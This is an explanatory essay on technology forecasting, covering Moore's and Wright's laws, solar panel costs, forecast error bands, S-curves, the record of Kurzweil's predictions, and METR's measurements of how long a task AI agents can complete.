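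In the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a roadmap of the performance the industry needed from its materials and machines, and by what date. A new generation of chips requires better light sources, chemicals and manufacturing equipment, which come from different companies. A supplier that is ready years before the others has nobody to sell to, so a shared date makes it safer for every supplier to invest. The historian David Brock says the roadmap turned Moore's law "from a prediction to a self-fulfilling prophecy".

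Moore agreed. He said in 1996 that everyone in the industry knew they would fall behind if they didn't stay on the curve, and in 2005 that the law "is really about economics". Mead called the law a matter of "people's belief system", because people put their energy into what they believe is possible. Craig Barrett, a former head of Intel, said in 2002 that the company didn't accept growing complexity as "an excuse not to keep it going".

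### Curves that nobody was watching

Kelly thinks Moore and Mead overstated the role of belief, since some curves began long before anyone noticed them. The density of magnetic storage started to rise exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article and about fifty years before the storage trend had a name. When the biophysicist Rob Carlson first published curves for the falling cost of DNA sequencing, reviewers told him they knew of no evidence that it was falling exponentially. In Kurzweil's plot, computing per dollar rises across five technologies, and the makers of the earliest machines had no roadmap.

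This is good evidence that progress can follow a steady curve without a published forecast, but it doesn't show that such progress can happen without effort. The engineers who built disk drives in 1956 hadn't heard of any law predicting their progress, but they had salaries, customers and competitors to motivate them.

Kelly also compares technologies that had similar backing. The power of processors doubled every 21 months and the density of memory chips every 16 months, although the same industry made both. At those rates, after ten years processors would be about 50 times as powerful and memory chips about 180 times as dense. Kelly concludes that the gap comes from the technologies themselves. He adds that most technical progress, such as in the hardness of steel and the speed of electric motors, isn't exponential. Moore made a similar point in a 1975 speech by projecting that silicon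 wafers would be nearly two metres across by 2000 if their diameter kept growing at the same rate, but actual wafers reached 30 centimetres.

So people can't produce a steep curve wherever they want one. Chips had an unusual advantage because shrinking them improved them in many ways, whereas a larger aircraft needs more energy.

### IBM changes its mind

Nature seems to have much less control over the pace. According to The Technium, IBM led the disk-drive industry from 1956 to 1991 and increased the density of its disks by about 25% a year. It owned the patents, and this pace kept its profit margins high. In the 1980s competitors started selling smaller disks whose densities were lower but rising much faster. In 1990 IBM decided to improve by 60% a year. Its competitors sped up too, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100% a year.

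Growth of 25% a year gives a ninefold gain in a decade, and 60% gives a 110-fold gain. IBM's decision may not explain the whole change, because the company also introduced a much more sensitive reading head in the early 1990s. Still, for 35 years a nearly straight line had partly reflected the pace one company found comfortable, and someone looking at it in 1989 could easily have mistaken it for the natural pace of the technology.

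The chip industry did something similar. Moore recalled that once companies realised they were introducing a new manufacturing process every three years, they "changed the slope" by moving to every two years to get ahead of their competitors.

Kelly accepts all this, and concludes that people can change the slope of such a curve but not its direction. But the slope matters, because it determines when a technology reaches a given level. A thousand-fold gain takes ten years if a technology doubles every year, and 31 years if it improves by 25% a year. If the slope were low enough, people alive today would see hardly any progress, even though the curve was still going up.

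Kelly doubts that anyone could stop Moore's law, because a single maverick who pushed ahead would restart the competition. This argument was more plausible when a small firm could make the best chips. A leading chip factory now costs well over $10 billion, so a maverick would first have to convince a lot of investors.

### Eighteen times the researchers

The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much effort Moore's law has taken. They start from an equation:

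growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Chip density grows about 35% a year, which doubles it every two years. To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers. For conglomerates such as IBM, they used patents to estimate how much of the spending went to semiconductors. Then they divided the total by the average pay of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired.

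Between 1971 and 2014, this effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate of chip density stayed roughly the same. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The figure depends on which companies' spending is included and how it is measured. The narrowest measure for the whole industry gives a factor of 8, while Intel's spending alone gives 347. The Intel figure is not very informative, because the company had only just started and did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

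If research productivity falls by 6.8% a year and effort stays flat, growth drops from 35% to about 18% after ten years and 9% after twenty. This assumes that research gets harder with time, regardless of progress. It more likely gets harder because people have already made the easier improvements, as Bloom and colleagues suggest. A slower industry would then reach the harder problems later. In that case, their figures imply that each doubling of density raises the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by about 14%.

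| Research effort from 1971 | Growth in 1981 | Growth in 1991 | Growth in 2014 | Gain in density by 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 18-fold, as it did | 35% | 35% | 35% | over 3 million-fold |
| Flat, and research gets harder every year | 18% | 9% | 2% | about 130-fold |
| Flat, and research gets harder with each doubling | 21% | 15% | 9% | about 1,100-fold |

Under the more generous assumption in the last row, chips in 2014 would have been about as dense as real chips were in 1991.

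Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. Bloom and colleagues find that it has dropped by about 5% a year for crop yields and has declined at more than 85% of the firms they examined. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without raising the growth rate.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it's not surprising that doubling their density again takes more people than the first doubling did. In absolute terms, a researcher in 2014 added nearly 200,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as one in 1971. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, because his model has knowledge growing in proportion to the computing already available. That is the same exponential baseline that *Must-Read* calls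 odd.

The data also don't prove that all the extra researchers were necessary. Chip companies were getting richer and may have hired more people simply because they could afford to. If so, effort followed the curve and some of it was wasted.

### The thermostat

Effort can also follow a curve and make it at the same time, as Scott Alexander describes in the Slate Star Codex blog post *Does Reality Drive Straight Lines On Graphs* (2019). He starts with a graph on which American air pollution falls at the same rate before and after the Clean Air Act. Some people take this as proof that the law made no difference, but he points out that by the same reasoning, no invention in the history of chips mattered. The line for Moore's law doesn't bend in the 1980s, for example, when engineers began using a new kind of ultraviolet laser to print circuits.

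He explains Moore's law as a control system in which varying effort keeps the line straight. Physics allows transistors to shrink at a certain pace, and companies commit to that pace. They can relax elsewhere if one part of the work goes unexpectedly well, and they put more money into any part that gets stuck until it's no longer a problem.

A thermostat does the same for a house. When it keeps the temperature indoors at 20 degrees all winter, the boiler's work shows up in the gas bill rather than on the thermometer. In Alexander's example of air pollution, the effect of a new invention might show up in the price of cars rather than in cleaner air. For chips, the equivalent of the gas bill is the research spending that Bloom and colleagues added up. It rose 18-fold, as we would expect if companies were working harder and harder to keep to a fixed schedule.

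Alexander worries that his idea could become an excuse for dismissing any evidence that a favourite policy failed. A control system can explain a straight line whether or not a particular law or invention mattered. His example may also have a simpler explanation. One reader commented that the 1990 amendments to the Act hadn't changed the 1970s standards for the four pollutants on the graph, so there was no reason to expect a bend that year.

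### A curve in production that looks like a curve in time

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of making an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time a factory doubled the total number it had ever made. Researchers have since found this pattern, known as the *experience curve* or *Wright's law*, in many other products. The formula is

cost = initial cost × (total production ÷ initial production)^(−b)

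If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, then b is about 0.32. Time doesn't appear in the formula, so a factory that closes for ten years should reopen with the same costs as before.

Yet an experience curve can look exactly like Moore's law. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, credit this observation to Devendra Sahal, who made it in 1979. If total production grows exponentially at a steady rate r, cost falls exponentially at the rate b × r, where b is the exponent of the experience curve. Cost plotted against time on a logarithmic scale is then a straight line, even though cost depends only on production.

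Suppose a product costs $100, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%, and total production doubles every two years. After ten years, the factories stop expanding and keep making as much each year as they did in their best year.

| Year | Cost if production keeps growing | Cost if yearly output levels off in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 10 | $33 | $33 |
| 20 | $11 | $20 |
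| 30 | $3.50 | $17 |

After year 10, the next doubling of total production takes about three years instead of two, the one after that nearly six, and the third more than eleven. The line of cost against time bends, even though no factory closes and no engineer loses a job. Someone who had plotted only cost and time would have had no warning of this.

Sahal's result makes it very hard to use ordinary data to tell the two explanations apart. Lafond and colleagues examined 51 products and technologies and found that total production had mostly grown along a smooth exponential. To find out whether production or time matters, researchers need production to fluctuate, and it usually doesn't.

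Even a perfect match between cost and production wouldn't show which causes which. More production can lower costs, but falling costs can also increase production, because low prices attract buyers. There is also some evidence against the experience curve. Lafond and colleagues cite Funk and Magee, who found that technologies can improve a lot before companies produce them in any quantity.

### What happened to solar panels

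In 2009, Kelly used solar panels to argue against Mead. He reasoned that if belief were enough to produce a Moore's law, solar panels should have had one, because they contain silicon, as chips do, and investors would have loved it. Panel costs, he said, had been falling for two decades "but not exponentially".

Kelly was wrong about the curve. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, put the cost of a panel at $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. The cost fell about 9% a year in the first period and 11% in the second. This is much slower than Moore's law, but the three points are close to an exponential. A silicon shortage between 2005 and 2008 raised the price of silicon and may have misled him.

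Kavlak and colleagues also studied why panels became cheaper. They wrote an equation for the cost of a panel, with variables such as its efficiency, the amount of silicon in it and the size of the factory. Between 1980 and 2012, for example, efficiency rose from 8% to about 15%, and a typical factory grew from making 1 megawatt of panels a year to 1,000. They calculated how much the change in each variable had lowered the cost, then judged what had caused that change. They attribute 59% of the fall in cost to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to *learning by doing*, the small improvements that come from routine production.

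The researchers estimate that policies that created a market for solar power, such as subsidies and guaranteed prices, account for about 60% of the fall in cost. This figure combines the effects of scale, learning by doing and half of the research, assuming that private companies did half the useful research and that the policies prompted them to do it. This probably gives the policies too much credit, because some customers would have bought panels anyway, for satellites or remote telephone masts. But even if private research had achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the policies would still account for nearly a third. Government research explains roughly another 30%, according to MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*.

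Martin Green, a pioneer of solar cells, thinks this kind of accounting leaves out luck. He argues in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?* (Green, 2019) that solar power would probably still be expensive without chance interactions between particular people and events. If he's right, the curve was even less inevitable than it appears from the policy figures.

Solar panel prices have fallen about tenfold since 2012. *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026) reports that Chinese panels cost $0.11 per watt by September 2026. The world's solar capacity grew roughly thirtyfold over that time, or about five doublings. At the old rate of 20% per doubling, the price should have fallen only to about $0.35. The difference may be partly real progress and partly manufacturers selling at very thin margins. *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, an October analysis by Shanghai Metals Market (2026), describes weak demand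 and rising production costs that sellers could not fully pass on.

A price can also move for reasons unrelated to technology. Panels cost $0.30 per watt in the United States, nearly three times the Chinese price. *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%* (Casey, 2026) reports that the median price of panels imported into the United States has risen by more than 40% since the government imposed new tariffs. A chart of American prices would now bend upward, although manufacturers still know how to make cheap panels.

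Solar therefore counts against the claim that the technology alone determines the curve. It doesn't show that belief is enough either, since governments in Japan, Germany, China and elsewhere paid for research and factories.

### Sudden changes in effort

To tell whether research effort drives the curve or follows it, researchers need cases where effort changed suddenly for reasons unrelated to how well the technology was doing. If the curve bends after such a change, effort drives it, and if it continues as before, time or outside progress does.

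The Second World War provides many such cases, because the United States ordered ships and vehicles according to military need. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected cost data on more than 500 military products, and 152 monthly records of the labour needed to build particular ships, aircraft and vehicles. Ford began making one armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and cut production sharply the following spring. Even as output dropped, the hours of work per car kept falling roughly in line with the total number Ford had built.

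Across all the data, about half of the fall in costs came from experience with the product, and the other half from a trend that continued regardless of production. This partly supports both sides. A large increase in orders does make a product cheaper sooner, but a good part of the improvement doesn't depend on orders for that product. That part still takes effort, because it includes better tools and methods that people developed in other industries. The effect of experience also varied widely between products.

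The space race is an example of a sudden cut in funding. In 1953 the US Air Force plotted the speed records of aircraft since the Wright brothers. According to The Technium, the curve implied that machines could reach orbital speed within four years and the Moon soon afterwards, if anyone wanted to pay for it. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and Americans landed on the Moon in 1969. But NASA's budget had peaked in the mid-1960s and fell steeply over the next decade. Fifty years after the landing, nobody had travelled faster than the crew of Apollo 10. Speeds stopped rising when funding was cut, but they might have stopped soon anyway, because doubling a spacecraft's speed takes at least four times the energy and few people had any use for the extra speed.

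Solar power may soon provide a better test. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reported in *PV Chart of the Week* that panel shipments to China, the largest market, were expected to fall in 2026. If worldwide production stops growing but costs keep falling at the old yearly rate, that would be strong evidence against Wright's law. Researchers would have to look at costs, not prices, since a glut can temporarily lower prices without any progress.

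For chips, we would learn the most from a deep and lasting cut in research worldwide. We would learn little from a cut in one country, because its companies could still learn from foreign ones. Even if research effort stopped growing worldwide, the effect would take time to show. Under the more generous assumption about research productivity, chips would be only about 9% less dense after three years than if effort had kept growing, a difference almost invisible on a logarithmic chart. After ten years they would be less than half as dense.

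## How well extrapolated curves have predicted

A forecaster can extend a trend line without knowing what drives the trend. Researchers test how often this works by *hindcasting*. They take a series of past costs, hide the data after a certain year, forecast the hidden years from the earlier ones and compare the forecasts with the actual costs.

### Six rules and 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the first rigorous comparison of this kind. They collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They then tried six forecasting rules, of which three are basic:

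- **Moore's law**, in a general form, has cost falling by a constant percentage each year.
- **Wright's law** is the experience curve, in which cost depends on total production to date.
- **Goddard's law** has cost falling by a constant percentage each time yearly production doubles, so that all progress comes from economies of scale.

The other three combine these rules or apply Wright's law with a year's delay. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A rule that used both time and total production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison. Because it had two explanatory variables, it had fitted the random variation in each series along with the trend.

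The choice of technology affected forecast accuracy about ten times as much as the choice of forecasting rule. Beer and refined sugar were among the easiest to forecast. Lafond and colleagues later found that forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between the two adds little evidence that a forecast is right.

### How wide the error band should be

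Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so if a shortage raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price and doesn't return to the old line. If each year's shock is independent, the variance of the forecast error is

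K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes behind the forecast. The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the slope, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back.

Farmer and Lafond checked this against more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A parameter θ allows for this, and the variance becomes

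K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

A value of 0.63 for θ matched the errors well at nearly every horizon.

For solar panels, the logarithm of cost had fallen by 0.10 a year on average, with K at 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record. Ten years ahead, the formula gives a variance of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.73. A 95% band extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, or 1.43, and because these are logarithms, that means multiplying or dividing the central forecast by e^1.43, about 4.2. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, which gives these forecasts in 2013 dollars:

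| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% band | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (2023) | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 4.2 |
| 20 (2033) | $0.11 | $0.01 to $1.07 | 9.6 |

Even for a technology that has long been getting cheaper, the band at both horizons includes no progress at all. The forecast has held up so far. For 2026 it gives a central price of $0.22 and a band from $0.04 to $1.21. The Chinese price of $0.11 is about $0.08 in 2013 dollars, which is below the central forecast but well inside the band.

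Kurzweil forecasts dates, and an error in cost can be converted into an error in time. If the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year, an error of 1.43 in that logarithm equals an error of about 14 years. So a forecaster in 2013 who predicted the year when panels would reach $0.30 could easily have been wrong by a decade.

Kurzweil chose transistors, one of the few technologies whose cost curve is steep enough to predict dates. They are much better for this purpose than solar panels because their cost fell five times as fast, while their yearly shocks were only 1.6 times as large. Twenty years ahead, the same formula gives a 95% band of about 35-fold in either direction, but transistor cost falls so fast that this amounts to only seven years early or late.

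These bands assume that progress will vary about as much in the future as it did in the past. Farmer and Lafond also found that progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast when they looked more than 11 years ahead, though few of their series were long enough to test this.

### Curves against experts

The main alternative to extending a curve is to ask experts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both methods on six energy technologies, using costs observed in 2019. The models' forecasts were closer to those costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges were more likely to include the true cost. Rupert Way, one of the researchers, notes in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs* that the test looked at most ten years ahead.

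All the methods, both expert forecasts and extrapolated curves, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Forecasters made the opposite error with nuclear power. According to Farmer and Lafond, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

Moore's law has also predicted transistor counts well over a short period. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes how researchers fitted it to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. Every observation from the next four years fell within the forecast range, but four years is only two doublings. In a longer test, with models trained on data up to 2000 and tested on 2016, both Moore's law and ordinary S-curves did worse than a Lotka–Volterra model, which comes from ecology and allows growing populations to affect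 one another.

### From aircraft to orbit

The US Air Force's 1953 speed chart is the best-known success of curve-reading because it predicted orbit within four years, and Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. But the aircraft records of the time don't lead to that date by themselves. By The Technium's figures, the Wright brothers flew at 60 km/h in 1905 and an F-100 Super Sabre reached 1,215 km/h in 1953, so speed doubled about every 11 years. Orbit requires about 28,000 km/h, or four and a half more doublings, which a straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches around 2003. If the line starts instead from the first flight in 1903, at 6.8 km/h, it reaches orbital speed around 1983.

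The Air Force could get an answer of four years only by using a line that already bent upward or by including rockets, such as Germany's V-2, which had flown at more than 5,000 km/h in the 1940s. Either choice is defensible, but the chart's success depended on making one of them.

Speed had to rise 23-fold in four years to reach orbit on time. At that rate, it would have passed the speed of light around 1970. Instead, the crew of Apollo 10 reached just under 40,000 km/h in 1969, only 1.4 times orbital speed. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,000 km/h from 1976 until 2003, and airliners now fly about as fast as they did in the 1960s.

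A forecaster who can choose what to measure after seeing the results can make almost any curve appear to continue. The speed curve, for example, can be extended by including uncrewed probes. In 2024 NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 km/h, 17 times the speed of Apollo 10. That is a doubling about every 13 years, close to the pace of aircraft before 1953. But the probe got most of its speed by falling toward the Sun, and people can't travel in it.

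### The energy curve

Energy use followed its curve for much longer than speed did. In *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), the engineer J. Storrs Hall describes a trend of about 7% annual growth in usable energy, going back some 300 years to the first steam engines. He attributes roughly 3% to population growth, 2% to more efficient machines and 2% to higher energy use per person. In the United States, energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s. Another fifty years of 2% growth would have raised it to about 2.7 times its 1973 level, but it is now lower than it was in 1973.

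Physical limits are a poor explanation for why the curve bent in 1973. Excluding efficiency gains, Hall's path implies that raw energy consumption grows about 5% a year. At that rate, after a little over two centuries, the United States alone would use energy as fast as the Earth absorbs it from sunlight. The curve therefore had to bend eventually, but in 1973 it was still far from that limit.

Cost fits the timing better. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974. Farmer and Lafond report that coal prices have shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and that nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive over the period they examined. Rising use is hard to sustain if the price doesn't fall.

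Hall puts much of the blame on regulation, especially of nuclear power, and on a culture that came to see using energy as bad. Regulation and cost are hard to separate, because stricter rules and longer delays helped make reactors expensive. But France built reactors quickly, and growth in its energy use still slowed sharply after 1973. That suggests demand was changing too, since a family that already has a heated house, two cars and a refrigerator has less use for another 2% of energy each year than its grandparents did.

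The break probably has no single cause. But if Hall is even half right, a 300-year trend ended partly because people changed what they permitted and wanted, which could not have been predicted from the trend's length.

### Every exponential bends eventually

Theodore Modis, a physicist who turned to forecasting, argues that Kurzweil's exponentials are the early parts of S-curves. A population of bacteria doubles steadily until it begins to run out of food, and Modis expects technologies to meet limits of their own. The standard S-curve, the *logistic curve*, follows the rule

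growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L)

where y is the current level, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. When y is 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as on a true exponential. By the time it reaches half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved.

Modis is right that no physical quantity can grow exponentially forever, and Kurzweil agrees. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that Kurzweil knows "every exponential is just a sigmoid (or some other curve) in disguise". Forecasters therefore need to estimate when the curve will bend.

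Early data often can't show where growth will level off. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which growth is perfectly exponential until a technology reaches half its ceiling, and only then begins to slow. Two such technologies with ceilings of 1,000 and 5,000 have identical histories up to 500, so no one could tell them apart before that point, even with perfect measurements. With ordinary noisy data, fitted S-curves tend to put the bend close to the present and give very uncertain ceilings.

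Several predictions of slowdowns have failed. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, and became famous for it. He also expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising. Later forecasters repeatedly predicted an imminent world peak, but Sandberg and colleagues reported in 2021 that production was still increasing. In July 2020 researchers fitted a curve to Covid-19 cases and predicted a total of about 14 million infections worldwide. The true number had passed ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote.

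More recent work is more encouraging. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, started with 1,362 histories of how technologies spread and narrowed them down to 120 mature ones, from canals to mobile phones. Most followed nearly the same shape, a lopsided S-curve in which growth slows a little differently from the logistic:

growth per year = k × y × (1 − (y/L)^(2/3))

Knowing the usual shape of a technology's diffusion curve partly compensates for limited early data. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its final level were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

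A forecaster can be nearly certain that solar power will level off and still have very little idea where, because the ceiling is hard to estimate while growth is close to exponential. The thesis puts solar power at somewhere between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. The working paper's 90% range for solar output in 2050 is 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold spread. For comparison, the world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024.

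These results also concern how widely people use a technology, which stops growing once everybody has, say, a phone. Kurzweil's curves mostly show performance per dollar, whose limits depend on physics and on what engineers can invent.

Kurzweil replies to Modis that a new paradigm takes over when the old one flattens, so a chain of S-curves forms a longer exponential. Aviation had a chain like this too. Jets replaced propellers, and rockets went far beyond jets, but no successor followed that was both faster and affordable. Computing's four paradigm changes were good evidence that a fifth was possible, but aviation shows that a run of successful changes doesn't guarantee the next.

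In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) recommends treating S-curves as regularities in the data, not as causes or universal laws. Tankwa also warns that careless use of them can turn contested political processes into "stories of inevitability". Both points apply to Modis's curves as much as to Kurzweil's.

### Why Kurzweil scores 86% or 7%

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted what life would be like in 2009, 2019 and later. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups together make up 86%, the figure his admirers usually quote.

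Other people have graded Kurzweil much lower. Stuart Armstrong recruited volunteers to assess the predictions for 2009, and their verdicts were split about evenly between right and wrong. In 2020 he asked a larger group to assess the predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half plainly false and only about a quarter true or nearly true. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu reviewed the records of several well-known futurists and gave Kurzweil a score of about 7%.

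The gap between 86% and about half comes mostly from the grading, since both scores are for Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He had predicted, for example, that people would commonly wear computers in their clothing and jewellery. A grader could mark this correct because such devices existed in 2009, or wrong because they were not common. Because Kurzweil knew what he had meant, he could easily choose the kinder reading.

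The further drop for 2019 fits the error formula, in which errors grow with the forecast horizon. Many of the later predictions also depended on several things going right. For example, Kurzweil expected displays in glasses and contact lenses to be routine by 2019, which needed advances in optics and batteries as well as customers willing to wear them. A grader would have to give little credit for near misses to reach a score as low as Luu's.

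Some of the failed predictions were wrong about timing. Kurzweil thought that by 2019 people would interact with computers mainly through gestures and spoken conversation. That was false in 2019, but it is much closer to the truth now that more than a billion people use AI. The delay still counts against Kurzweil because he claims to know the dates, though a reader who wants to know only the general direction of technology might forgive him for being seven years late.

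The percentages are not very informative without a comparison, because a forecaster who predicts that computers will get smaller can score better than one who attempts something harder. A fairer test would compare Kurzweil's answers to a set of precise questions with other experts' answers and with the predictions of a simple rule, such as "everything continues at its present rate". Nobody has done this for his 1999 predictions, and it is too late to ask the other experts now.

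### Two claims from 2001

Kurzweil's general claims are easier to test than his descriptions of daily life. In his 2001 essay, he claimed that the doubling time of computing per dollar was shrinking. Good evidence supports this up to 2001. Farmer and Lafond cite studies that found computers improving faster than exponentially over long periods.

Kurzweil's 2001 formula hasn't held since. By the figures in his 2024 book, $1,000 buys about 5 × 10^13 calculations per second, so the formula was about 200 times too high for 2023. At the recent pace of one doubling every year and a half, $1,000 will buy his 2001 estimate of a human brain's computing power around 2037, about 14 years later than the formula predicted. The gap would be smaller if we counted the less precise arithmetic that AI chips do very fast, but then we would be measuring a different kind of calculation.

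The second claim was that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Kurzweil concluded that a century of progress at the 2001 pace would take only 25 years, and that period ended in 2026. By that reckoning, the self-replicating nanomachines that a Nobel laureate had said were a hundred years away should exist by now, but nobody has built them. The closest thing is probably a bacterium that biologists produced by putting a laboratory-made genome into an existing cell. It might count on a generous reading, but it isn't what Kurzweil and the laureate were arguing about.

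Economic data also count against a steady doubling in the rate of progress. Output per hour in American business grew by nearly 3% a year in the decade around 2000, then about half as fast until 2019. Official statistics miss some improvements in quality, but progress four times as fast by 2021 should still have shown up in them.

One piece of evidence does support Kurzweil. Wagenvoort found that newer technologies spread faster than older ones, and that their growth rates have risen roughly exponentially over the centuries. Wagenvoort also warns that the data may exaggerate this trend, because they include only technologies that have nearly finished spreading. They therefore include slow-spreading inventions from the nineteenth century but leave out recent ones that are spreading just as slowly.

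### The forecast for 2029

Most people will judge Kurzweil by his prediction of human-level AI by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges hold long text conversations and try to tell the machine from people.

With three years left, the date looks far more plausible than most experts once thought. AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents can complete long software tasks. They are still much less dependable than people at many kinds of physical work, so they don't yet meet Kurzweil's broader standard of doing everything any human can do, which he could miss even if he wins the bet.

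Aaronson now thinks the Singularity has already started, but in 2008 he guessed in *The Singularity Is Far* that human-level AI would take "a slog of many more centuries or millennia". He based this partly on his own experience of AI research and partly on the number of easier questions that nobody could answer yet.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in a comment below the post that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of how to build AI as knowledge that it was far away. Yudkowsky wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible even when they were five years off. But he did not side with Kurzweil either, because he thought Moore's law was no use for predicting when researchers would have the necessary ideas.

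Yudkowsky's point about Aaronson has held up well. Cheaper computing turned out to matter a great deal for AI, which weakens his point about Moore's law. Still, Kurzweil's prediction for computing per dollar was 200 times too high, while his date for AI may be nearly right. This is possible mainly because AI companies spend billions on hardware, whereas his calculation included only the $1,000 worth that one person could afford.

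### Which curves people plot

Critics often object that Kurzweil plots the technologies that kept improving and leaves out the rest. Aaronson similarly complains that Kurzweil finds exponential curves everywhere, from transistors to the number of mobile phones, while progress in transport and energy seems to have slowed. Passenger aircraft speeds and processor clock speeds fit poorly with a pattern of continued exponential growth. Clock speeds rose quickly until the early 2000s and then nearly stopped rising, although other improvements kept making chips more powerful.

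The systematic tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, petrol and maize. This was sensible because they wanted to study technologies that improve, but they judged each technology on its complete data series. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse for ten could fail the test, although a forecaster at the halfway point would have seen a promising curve. Their error band may therefore be too narrow for someone forecasting a new technology today.

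Nagy and colleagues report that including or leaving out particular data made little difference to their basic results. But some failures could never have been included, because the study needed at least ten years of continuous prices and production figures, and a product that flops after three years doesn't generate that much data.

A forecaster can avoid the problem by naming a curve in advance and waiting to see how it continues. Kurzweil did this for computing per dollar. He may have chosen it because of its past growth, but data from after 2001 could not have influenced his choice. Computing per dollar kept growing exponentially after 2001, but more slowly than he predicted.

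## What the growth curves of AI depend on

Kurzweil had no graph of AI capabilities to support his 2029 date. Researchers have had one since March 2025, and many people now forecast AI progress by extending it.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person takes to do it. In the method that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and work through many steps, then tries each task six times. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

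chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task and b sets how sharply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the *50% time horizon*. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people do.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for recent models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% range | 80% horizon |
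|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 | 3.1 hours |

Mythos Preview's 17-hour horizon means it fails about half the time on tasks of that length, roughly two days of work, so its output needs a lot of checking. If the model's fitted curve holds at higher reliability, it succeeds 90% of the time only on tasks of about an hour, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about three minutes.

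In March 2025, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 131 days for models released since 2023. The latest fit gives 129 days. Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year, and doubling every 130 days or so multiplies it by about seven.

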